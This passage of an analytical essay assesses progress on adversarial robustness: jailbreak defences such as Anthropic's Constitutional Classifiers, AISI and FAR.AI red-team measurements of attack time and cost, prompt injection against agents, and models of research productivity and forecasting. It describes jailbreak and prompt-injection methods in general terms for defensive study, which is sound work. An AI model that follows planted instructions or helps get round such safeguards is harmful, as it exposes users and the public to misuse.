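From 2023, much of the field moved from image classifiers to large language models, which have a similar problem. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, but users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. This was the field's second attempt at this kind of problem, and it had ten years of broken defences to learn from.

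Work on language models has done better in one respect, because jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes an expert hours rather than a few minutes. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has found a jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and some leading models are still easy to break.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

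Rando and colleagues argue that security problems in language models are harder than the older image problem at every stage of the research. Two of the four authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, list Anthropic as their employer, and that company's defences are the best evidence of progress.

Their case studies include "unlearning", which shows how the problems became harder to define. It originally meant removing one training example so that nobody could distinguish the result from a model that had never seen it. That goal was precise enough for researchers to find exact solutions. Developers of language models now want to remove a whole subject, such as bioweapons, and keep the surrounding biology, but nobody can say exactly where the boundary is. Jailbreaks are similarly hard to define, as Carlini pointed out in Vienna, and there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on what an attacker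 may type.

The problems are also harder to solve, because developers can't generate strong attacks to train against as easily as they could for images. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better text attacks than programs do. Developers therefore train mostly against known attacks.

Researchers usually evaluate attacks and defences by using another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Judges can also undercount successful attacks. If a defence filters answers with a model much like the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

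Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from a simplified problem to real security problems. They accept that this may be part of the explanation, but reply that a field unable to solve precise problems has little hope of solving vague ones. That doesn't quite follow, because real systems allow defences that the image benchmark leaves out, such as banning a suspicious user or fixing a weakness the day after someone reports it.

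Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, some of which look harmless. They add that some new defences monitor the model's internals for signs of harmful output, much like the image detectors that attackers eventually bypassed.

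The other two views are that several layers of imperfect safeguards may be good enough, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that layered safeguards protect users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complex and secret. They also accept that newer models probably fail less often on average, but say that worst-case security has "barely improved", since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Several large tests since 2025 have measured how much effort those attacks take.

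### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than prevent every harmful answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define these jailbreaks as strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. They reason that someone without scientific training would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

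The defence surrounds the main model with additional models, including one that checks what the user writes and another that scores the answer as it appears and can cut it off. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then used the list to write large numbers of harmless and harmful conversations as training data.

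Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as complete as an unprotected model's.

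The prototype refused too many harmless questions for Anthropic to release it, so these hours don't show how secure a usable product would be. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

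In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to break its protections. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight of the challenge's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

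The public result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate $r$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0)=e^{-rT}$$

This probability is still 5% when $r$ is about $3/T$, so with $T$ at 4,720 hours, finding nothing is compatible with a true rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The public test found one in 3,700 hours. The formula treats every hour as equal, which favours the defence because skilled attackers learn as they go.

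### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to fix the weaknesses that further testing had revealed. The first version judged questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the question. The new version reads them together.

It also uses much less computation. A very small classifier, called a probe, reads the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

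Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four successive designs. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Added computation, relative to the first design | Real conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
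| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the most certain result. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds only about 1% to the computation a model needs. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless questions fell by 87%, but that figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the table, where the designs are more comparable, refusals fell by about a third, and the final version refused slightly more conversations than the two designs before it.

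It is harder to show that security improved, because so few attacks succeeded. At the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. The comparison is still rough because the questions, the payments and the model behind the classifiers changed between tests.

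Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But if it were as easy to break as the system in the public challenge, where attackers found one per 3,700 hours, they would have had a 63% chance of finding none. Only a much longer test could show that the final version is stronger by this measure.

Two later findings are further reasons not to read too much into the zeros. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after the new version appeared, AISI announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. If programs can take over work that used to need experts, the number of expert hours will be a less useful measure of a system's security.

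These tests were far more demanding than those for most image defences. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break its defence, let them adapt their attacks, and published their successes. But it did not give them the white-box access that image researchers usually assume. Attackers had to work from the model's responses, and Sharma and colleagues left some details of the method out of their paper for security reasons. These limits are realistic for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, but they make the results look better than they would if attackers could see everything.

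### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from only two models, which AISI does not name, so it does not establish the general trend that the wording suggests. The first model could be broken with an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. Some of the difference may therefore come from one developer not fixing a known vulnerability.

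Protection also varies with the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives the time needed to jailbreak a model as about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can remove the trained refusals cheaply and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer cannot repair a copy that someone has already downloaded.

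More intelligent models weren't noticeably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship ($R^2 = 0.097$, meaning that test scores explain less than 10% of the variation in resistance). AISI concludes that security depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into it. This is encouraging because companies can choose to do more, but it also means that the problem won't disappear just because models become more intelligent.

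AISI does not seem to have published a newer, similar comparison, but it has continued to break new models. In 2026 it developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology, which may reflect better protection against cyber misuse, although the models and requests were different.

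For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, according to the trade publication Forkast. Yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI said it had blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

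This record also depends on companies voluntarily giving AISI access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A minister said AISI was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI loses access to the best-protected systems, its figures could stop showing whether attacks are getting harder.

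### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, which organised the workshop where Carlini spoke, measures attacks in dollars. In July 2026 it tested four models with a toolkit that combines known jailbreak methods automatically. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these estimates:

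| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 |

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a jailbreak is to divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains why this can mislead. Suppose the toolkit tries 10,000 attacks at $1 each and 100 of them work, for an average of $100 per jailbreak. If the successes are scattered among many kinds of attack, an attacker should expect to spend about $100 to find one. But suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, with 100 versions of each, and every success belongs to the same kind. An attacker who tries every version of one kind before moving to the next would then spend about $5,000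 on average before reaching the kind that works. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak.

The estimates depend on an automatic grader, and people checked some of its decisions. The grader missed 21 of the 85 Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had labelled harmful, so the weaker models may be even easier to break than estimated. For two well-protected models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the checked sample contained no harmful answers, so nobody can tell from it how often the grader would miss one.

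FAR.AI warns that passing its test does not make a model secure. It held back some attacks and based its main figures on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also shows the value of learning from failure. It covered 7,826 harmful requests and used three other language models to vote on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises of a request almost never worked, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's responses. Fable 5 could fail on individual requests in this study and still withstand FAR.AI's test, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked across most of a subject.

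The gap between Grok and the strongest models suggests that much of the problem is now companies neglecting available defences. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that some other company already uses. It would have been hard to say the same of image classifiers, because even the best-defended model still fails on about a quarter of the test photographs.

### Where defences still fail

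Outside the best-funded systems, the record looks more like the one for images. Rando and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers retested defences for language models and found them less robust than first reported. These defences include methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model and for stopping users from retraining it to misbehave.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* reports a test of freely available safeguard models, which developers can place around a main model as filters. Many of them failed often, even against known attacks. The best filter was Google's Gemma 2, an ordinary language model that the researchers had given a short instruction and a few examples. Other teams had released specialised defences that did worse than this simple alternative, just as some image defences had left a model no more robust than before.

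Prompt injection may be even harder to prevent than jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail. This is more dangerous when the model can act, for example by sending messages or moving files. Success is often easy to measure, as Rando and colleagues point out, because one can check whether the model sent the e-mail, but the attacker can still write almost anything.

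Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a query is the command and which is data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that a language model has no such separation, because it treats everything as text from which to predict the next word. The agency concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way.

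This is an expert judgement, not a proof, and someone may still design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. For now, the NCSC advises companies to limit the damage through careful design. The Record reports that the NCSC author discussed a proposed solution that its inventor admitted would "massively limit" what AI agents could do. Anthropic similarly admits that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences against jailbreaks.

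### From a solution to a price

Researchers on image classifiers mostly wanted a model that no permitted change to an image could fool. The companies and institutes working on jailbreaks now ask how much time or money an attacker needs. Whether making attacks slower or more expensive counts as progress depends on what "solved" means.

The problem has not been solved in language models if a solution requires a proof of the kind that certified image defences provide. Such a proof would need a precise definition of harmful text, and none of the defences described here includes one.

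The problem also remains open in language models if the standard is that a model should fail only where a person would. Prompt injection succeeds when a model follows instructions planted in text it was given to read, but a human assistant who found a stranger's order in a letter would rarely carry it out. Jailbreaks are harder to judge by this standard, because people can also be talked into revealing things they shouldn't. Nobody seems to have measured how models and people compare.

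The results are more encouraging for engineers who need only a low enough failure rate. If an attack takes a few hours of expert work, or $14,000, most people who would misuse a model on impulse won't manage it, and the 2026 classifiers provide this protection with almost no effect on other users. They won't stop a government or a well-funded group. Once someone finds an attack, many others can also use it until the company notices and fixes the weakness.

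An attacker can choose among models as well. If several could help with the same harmful task, the price of that help is the lowest one on the list:

$$C=\min(C_1,C_2,\dots,C_n)$$

In FAR.AI's test this was $58, however well Anthropic and OpenAI had protected their own models. Better protection for one model helps society most when that model can do something dangerous that the others can't. AISI makes the related argument that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time, so strong safeguards on the leading models mainly delay when that ability becomes cheap for everyone. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to prepare.

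Attack time and robust accuracy are very different measures, so the 40-fold increase in attack time doesn't necessarily mean faster progress than on images, where the best robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74% in six years. Robust accuracy doesn't account for how long researchers needed to design an attack. AISI's attack on the better-protected model took seven hours to develop and then worked on most requests, so that model would have had low robust accuracy. Some of the broken image defences might have counted as progress by AISI's measure, since experts had to work hard to defeat them.

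## Whether paper counts and headcount predicted progress

Carlini's warning assumes that research effort is a reasonable guide to progress. One test is whether a curve fitted to the number of papers and the best CIFAR-10 score up to 2024 predicts later scores. It predicts a gain of about two to three points by 2026, but the record hasn't changed. Computing power explains the scores better than the number of papers does.

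### Two models of research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

$$\frac{\dot A_t}{A_t}=\alpha_t S_t$$

$A_t$ is whatever researchers are improving, and the left side is its proportional growth rate. $S_t$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha_t$ is their productivity. Many economic growth models assume $\alpha_t$ is constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential improvement.

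The best-known test in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper measures research effort by dividing semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chips improved at a constant rate, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much by the end. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, or by half about every ten years.

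The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. In the working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) give a range of 8-fold to 26-fold for the industry as a whole. They also found that research productivity in improving crop yields fell about 5% a year.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to expect exponential growth. After about 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took more people. Robustness research involves a similar choice of how to measure progress, which looks different in percentage points of accuracy than in the percentage of errors removed.

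The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt starts from diminishing returns. He proposes that in a field with many different problems, progress $B$ grows with the logarithm of all the resources $R$ spent so far:

$$B = a\ln R + c$$

Researchers tend to take the easiest opportunities first, so each doubling of total resources brings the same additional progress. If resources grow exponentially, progress grows linearly. Cotton-Barratt cites drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources. He expects returns to be higher than this when a field is new and lower when it is nearly exhausted.

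His rule becomes an experience curve if independent improvements multiply. For example, two changes that each halve a cost would together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of effort then cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, a pattern manufacturers have long observed. The same formula can describe a classifier's error rate.

### Productivity in adversarial robustness

Without yearly figures for people or money, we have to use paper counts to measure research effort. The table applies the approach of Bloom and colleagues to the best model on CIFAR-10. The model's error rate is the share of test images it gets wrong under attack.

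| Period | New papers | Error rate of the best model | Errors removed per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 to late 2019 | up to 1,500 | 56.0% to 40.5% | at least 19% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2024 | 7,500–9,000 | 40.5% to 26.3% | about 5% |
| Mid-2024 to 2026 | 6,500–7,500 | no change | 0% |

The first row includes every paper on Carlini's list in November 2019, assumed to be at most 1,500. Some of those papers date from before 2018, so early papers probably achieved more than the table shows. Even on these figures, productivity fell to about a quarter of its starting level in roughly three years, whereas a fall of that size took about twenty years in chips.

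The table may overstate the fall in productivity. The list grew to include attacks on chest X-ray models and, later, jailbreaks. If about as many people as before worked on general image defences while everyone else moved to new subjects, the table would show falling productivity even though each person working on defences achieved as much as ever.

Duplication is another possible cause. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas, because some of them will do the same work as others. The many variants of adversarial training may be an example.

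Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest that a large volume of papers can slow a field. They studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, and that when new ideas arrive too fast, none gets enough attention to spread. Consistent with this, they estimate that the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

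They also measured how disruptive each paper was, meaning how much later authors tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. The last column shows their estimates multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers in the subject per year | Share that are disruptive | Share in the most disruptive 5% | Implied number in the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
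| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger subjects still produce more highly disruptive papers, but each additional paper contributes much less. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year raises the number of highly disruptive ones by only two thirds.

In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a subject's age might explain the pattern, since subjects tend to grow as they mature. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but can't rule out other causes. They also studied whole subjects such as artificial intelligence, while research on adversarial examples is a specialism with about 2,900 papers a year.

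Citations are also a poor guide to whether a field is stuck for a bad reason. Adversarial training has dominated work on image robustness since 2018, as Chu and Evans would expect in a crowded field, but this is largely because it held up under retesting when most competing defenses failed.

### Extending the curve

An experience curve for robustness has the form

$$E=E_0\left(\frac{R}{R_0}\right)^{-b}$$

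$E$ is the best model's error rate under attack, $R$ is the total number of papers, and $E_0$ and $R_0$ are their starting values. The numbers below are an illustration, not a published forecast.

Between 2019 and 2024 the total number of papers grew from about 1,000 to about 9,000, and the error rate fell from 40.5% to 26.3%. This gives $b = 0.196$, so the error rate falls by 12.7% each time the number of papers doubles. Reducing it to 10% (90% robust accuracy) would take another 7.1 doublings, for a total of about 1.2 million papers. That is twice the number of arXiv papers, on all subjects, that Carlini and colleagues searched for their benchmark. At the current rate of publication, reaching that total would take more than 400 years.

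The curve also predicts how the total number of papers should have grown since 2024. The actual total had reached 13,697 by September 2025 and, by Waseda University's count, 16,503 a year later. The table shows the predictions for different readings of the earlier counts.

| Papers in 2019 and 2024 | Errors removed per doubling | Doublings needed to reach 90% | Predicted accuracy at 13,697 papers | Predicted accuracy at 16,503 papers |
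|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 9,000 | 12.7% | 7.1 | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 12.2% | 7.4 | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 1,500 and 9,000 | 15.4% | 5.8 | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| 1,500 and 10,000 | 14.6% | 6.1 | 75.5% | 76.5% |

Every version of the formula predicts a RobustBench score of at least 75%, but the best so far is 73.71%. Counting only defence papers would give the same results if they had stayed a constant share of the total, because the formula depends only on how many times the number of papers doubled.

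Counting people instead of papers would change the results only if the average number of authors per paper changed. Suppose it rose from three in 2019 to four in 2024. Ninefold growth in papers would then mean twelvefold growth in author names, and each doubling would remove 11.3% of errors instead of 12.7%. Reaching 90% would take eight doublings.

The miss doesn't refute the curve, because the record moves in jumps. It also stalled between March 2021 and 2023, then rose by four points. A similar jump next year could put the score back on the curve.

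The steadiness of the curve before 2024 is also misleading, because a curve of this kind fits any two points exactly. A point in between is a better test of the fit. By October 2020 the best score was already 65.87%. If the literature grew at a constant rate between 2019 and 2024, each doubling removed 24% of errors up to that date and only 10% afterwards. At the slower rate since then, reaching 90% would take more than nine doublings.

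The long-range forecast also depends on the unit of progress. If each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, as Cotton-Barratt's original formula implies when $B$ is accuracy, reaching 90% takes only 3.6 doublings. The two versions differ more than tenfold in the number of papers needed to reach 90%, but both predict about 76% at 13,697 papers, so that test can't show which is right.

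Neither formula includes a ceiling below 100%. If the limit is about 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues' study of human accuracy suggests, more papers could bring researchers closer to it but not past it.

### Papers or computing power

The number of papers, computing power and the supply of synthetic training images all grew between 2019 and 2024. A curve fitted to any one of them would have closely matched the fall in the error rate, so a good fit is weak evidence of what caused the improvement.

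Two models from a single paper by Bartoldson and colleagues help separate the effect of computing power from that of the number of papers. More computing power raised the score from 71.59% to 73.71%. According to the experience curve, a gain of that size should have taken the field about 4,400 more papers.

New ideas without more computing power have recently achieved much less. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images scored 67.31% in 2023. A model published in 2024 with the same network design and number of synthetic images, but a new training objective, scored 67.73%, only 0.4 points higher.

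The results since 2024 fit the explanation that computing power was the main cause of progress. Researchers added at least 6,500 papers, but nobody submitted a model trained with enough additional computation to beat the record, and the score stalled. It should have kept rising if the number of papers were the main cause. The evidence is limited, because teams may have stopped submitting models for lack of interest.

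Papers still mattered, because larger networks would have gained nothing under attack without adversarial training. But adversarial training depended on a few papers rather than on the total number published. Only about a dozen of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard ever held the record.

The count also missed some of the most useful work. The four-point jump in 2023 relied on a better image generator, and researchers had developed such generators mainly to make pictures. Bloom and colleagues discuss the same problem in chip research, where an advance in another branch of materials science can raise apparent research productivity. Someone forecasting progress in alignment from the number of alignment papers would make a similar mistake if the decisive method came from another field.

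### The chance of a complete solution

An experience curve describes gradual improvement, so predicting when researchers will solve the problem completely requires another kind of model. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes one. It assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty $D$, and that researchers solve it once they have put in $D$ units of work, with no partial results before then.

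For adversarial examples, the unit could be one paper. Nobody knows $D$ even to the nearest power of ten, so the model treats every doubling between a minimum $x$ and a maximum $y$ as equally likely to contain it. The probability that $z$ papers are enough is then

$$P(D\le z)=\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

If $z$ papers have appeared without a solution, all values of $D$ up to $z$ drop out, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%. The chance that the next doubling brings a solution becomes

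$$P(D\le 2z\mid D>z)=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(y/z)}$$

The formula no longer includes the minimum. With 13,697 papers and an assumed maximum of one million, the result is $0.693/4.29$, or about 16%. The September 2026 total and the current rate of 2,900 papers a year give about a 4% chance of a solution in the next year.

These figures depend heavily on the maximum, for which there is no evidence.

| Assumed maximum difficulty | Chance of a solution in the next doubling |
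|---|---|
| 50,000 papers | 54% |
| 100,000 papers | 35% |
| 1 million papers | 16% |
| 10 million papers | 11% |
| 100 million papers | 8% |

Raising the maximum from 100,000 to 10 million would cut the chance from 35% to 11%, even with no new information about adversarial examples.

A fixed maximum also makes the estimated chance of success rise as failures accumulate. In the million-paper version, the chance that the next doubling of papers brings success would be 30% after 100,000 papers without success, and 100% after 500,000. The estimate rises only because the model excludes any difficulty above a million papers.

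The Global Priorities Project discusses an alternative without a maximum, the Pareto distribution. It gives every doubling the same chance of success:

$$P(D\le 2z\mid D>z)=1-2^{-\alpha}$$

The chance is again 16% if the shape parameter $\alpha$ is 0.25, and 50% if $\alpha$ is 1. The project suggests estimating $\alpha$ from a broad range of solved problems. That sample would leave out problems that people tried and failed to solve, so it would probably overstate the chance of a solution in the next doubling.

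Both versions assume that a solution exists. Suppose instead that there was a 20% chance at the outset that the problem was impossible, and that otherwise solving it would take between 100 and one million papers. After 13,697 papers without a solution, the chance that it is impossible rises to 35%. The chance of success in the next doubling of the paper count is then about 10%, compared with 16% if a solution is certain to exist.

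The model is still useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who accepts the version with a maximum, and thinks the next doubling of work has a 50% chance of solving adversarial examples, must also believe that the problem will almost certainly take fewer than about 55,000 papers. But the record can't test the model itself, because one unsolved problem is compatible with almost any distribution of difficulty that extends beyond the work already done.

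### A forecasting contest

Forecasters can also use information that these formulas leave out. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their first set of forecasts with the results.

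| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress exceeded the forecasts on every benchmark except robustness, where it fell short. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were quickly becoming more capable while their safety improved slowly.

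The forecasters had expected a gain of about four points, but there was none. RobustBench dates the 66.56% model to March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The experience curve would have done only slightly better, giving about 69% for June 2022, assuming the literature grew at its average rate for 2019 to 2024.

The contrast with mathematics is less solid than it looks in the table. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model Google announced on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. Until then the best result had been about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well as robustness.

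The following year's results nevertheless confirmed the gap between progress in mathematics and in robustness. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The original forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023 and 52% for 2025, so mathematics was at least two years ahead of schedule. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy reached 70.69% in 2023, about a year later than forecast. It rose to 73.71% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Steinhardt's second review covered only MATH and MMLU, so it didn't compare the later robustness scores with the forecasts.

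The forecasts for 2023 also varied by forecaster. On MMLU, a new round of Hypermind forecasts had a median of 72.5%, far below the 86.4% result. Steinhardt and the crowd on another platform, Metaculus, came much closer. AI experts in a separate tournament also seemed to do better than its generalist forecasters, although Steinhardt had to judge them partly on forecasts for 2024. Hypermind's participants had little reason to work hard, since prizes in the original contest averaged about $20 per person per question.

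Steinhardt also tried to explain the gain on MATH between 2022 and 2023, which he put at 18 points. By his rough estimate, 11 points came from using GPT-4, a larger model that OpenAI had trained on more data and with a better balance between size and data. Training it to write out solutions step by step added about eight, and using less mathematical training material lowered the score by about one. Most of the improvement was therefore a by-product of building a better general model. A count of papers about solving mathematics problems would have left out that work, just as the count of robustness papers left out the work on image generators.

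The robustness result is weak evidence about safety research in general. Unlike the results for MATH and MMLU, it fell within the forecasters' 90% range, so they had treated a score that low as plausible. The record also moves in jumps, so progress can look slow or fast depending on the date. In June 2022 the record had been unchanged for 15 months, and a year later it was four points higher.

The benchmarks also left different amounts of room for improvement. A model that scores 7% on MATH can gain 40 points from one good idea, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 66.56%, with a possible ceiling of about 90%. The four-point gain the forecasters expected would have closed about a sixth of that gap in a year.

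The contest included only one benchmark related to safety, and that benchmark covered one dataset and one kind of attack. Its result therefore can't distinguish slow progress across safety research from slow progress on this one problem.

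## How other reliability problems in machine learning fared

Adversarial robustness has fared worse than most comparable reliability problems. Since 2019 image classifiers have become much better at handling blurred, noisy or newly collected photographs. Researchers also found training methods with mathematical guarantees for two privacy problems. The closest parallel to adversarial robustness in image classifiers is in Go, where superhuman programs kept losing to opponents trained to beat them, even after researchers tried to defend the programs. Nobody seems to have counted the papers on these other problems as Carlini did for adversarial robustness, so the comparison has to rest on dates and results.

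### Photographs nobody chose to be difficult

Even without an attacker, the data a model encounters in use often differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) measured a mild form of it by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set, now called ImageNetV2, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 one. But each point of improvement on an old test set came with more than a point on the new one, so ordinary progress was already narrowing the gap.

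A harsher test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) scores a network by comparing its errors with those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The average over all 15 corruptions is 100% for AlexNet by definition and was about 77% for ResNet-50, a standard network when the test appeared.

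ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on clean photographs, which accounted for most of its lead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) therefore measured how much accuracy each network lost when the images were corrupted. By that measure, robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, so an observer in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

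Progress on making image classifiers reliable on new kinds of images had stalled, but it resumed when developers began training on very large numbers of images collected from the web. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP matched an older network's 76.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2, compared with the older network's 64.3%. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, CLIP scored 88.9% and the older network 37.7%.

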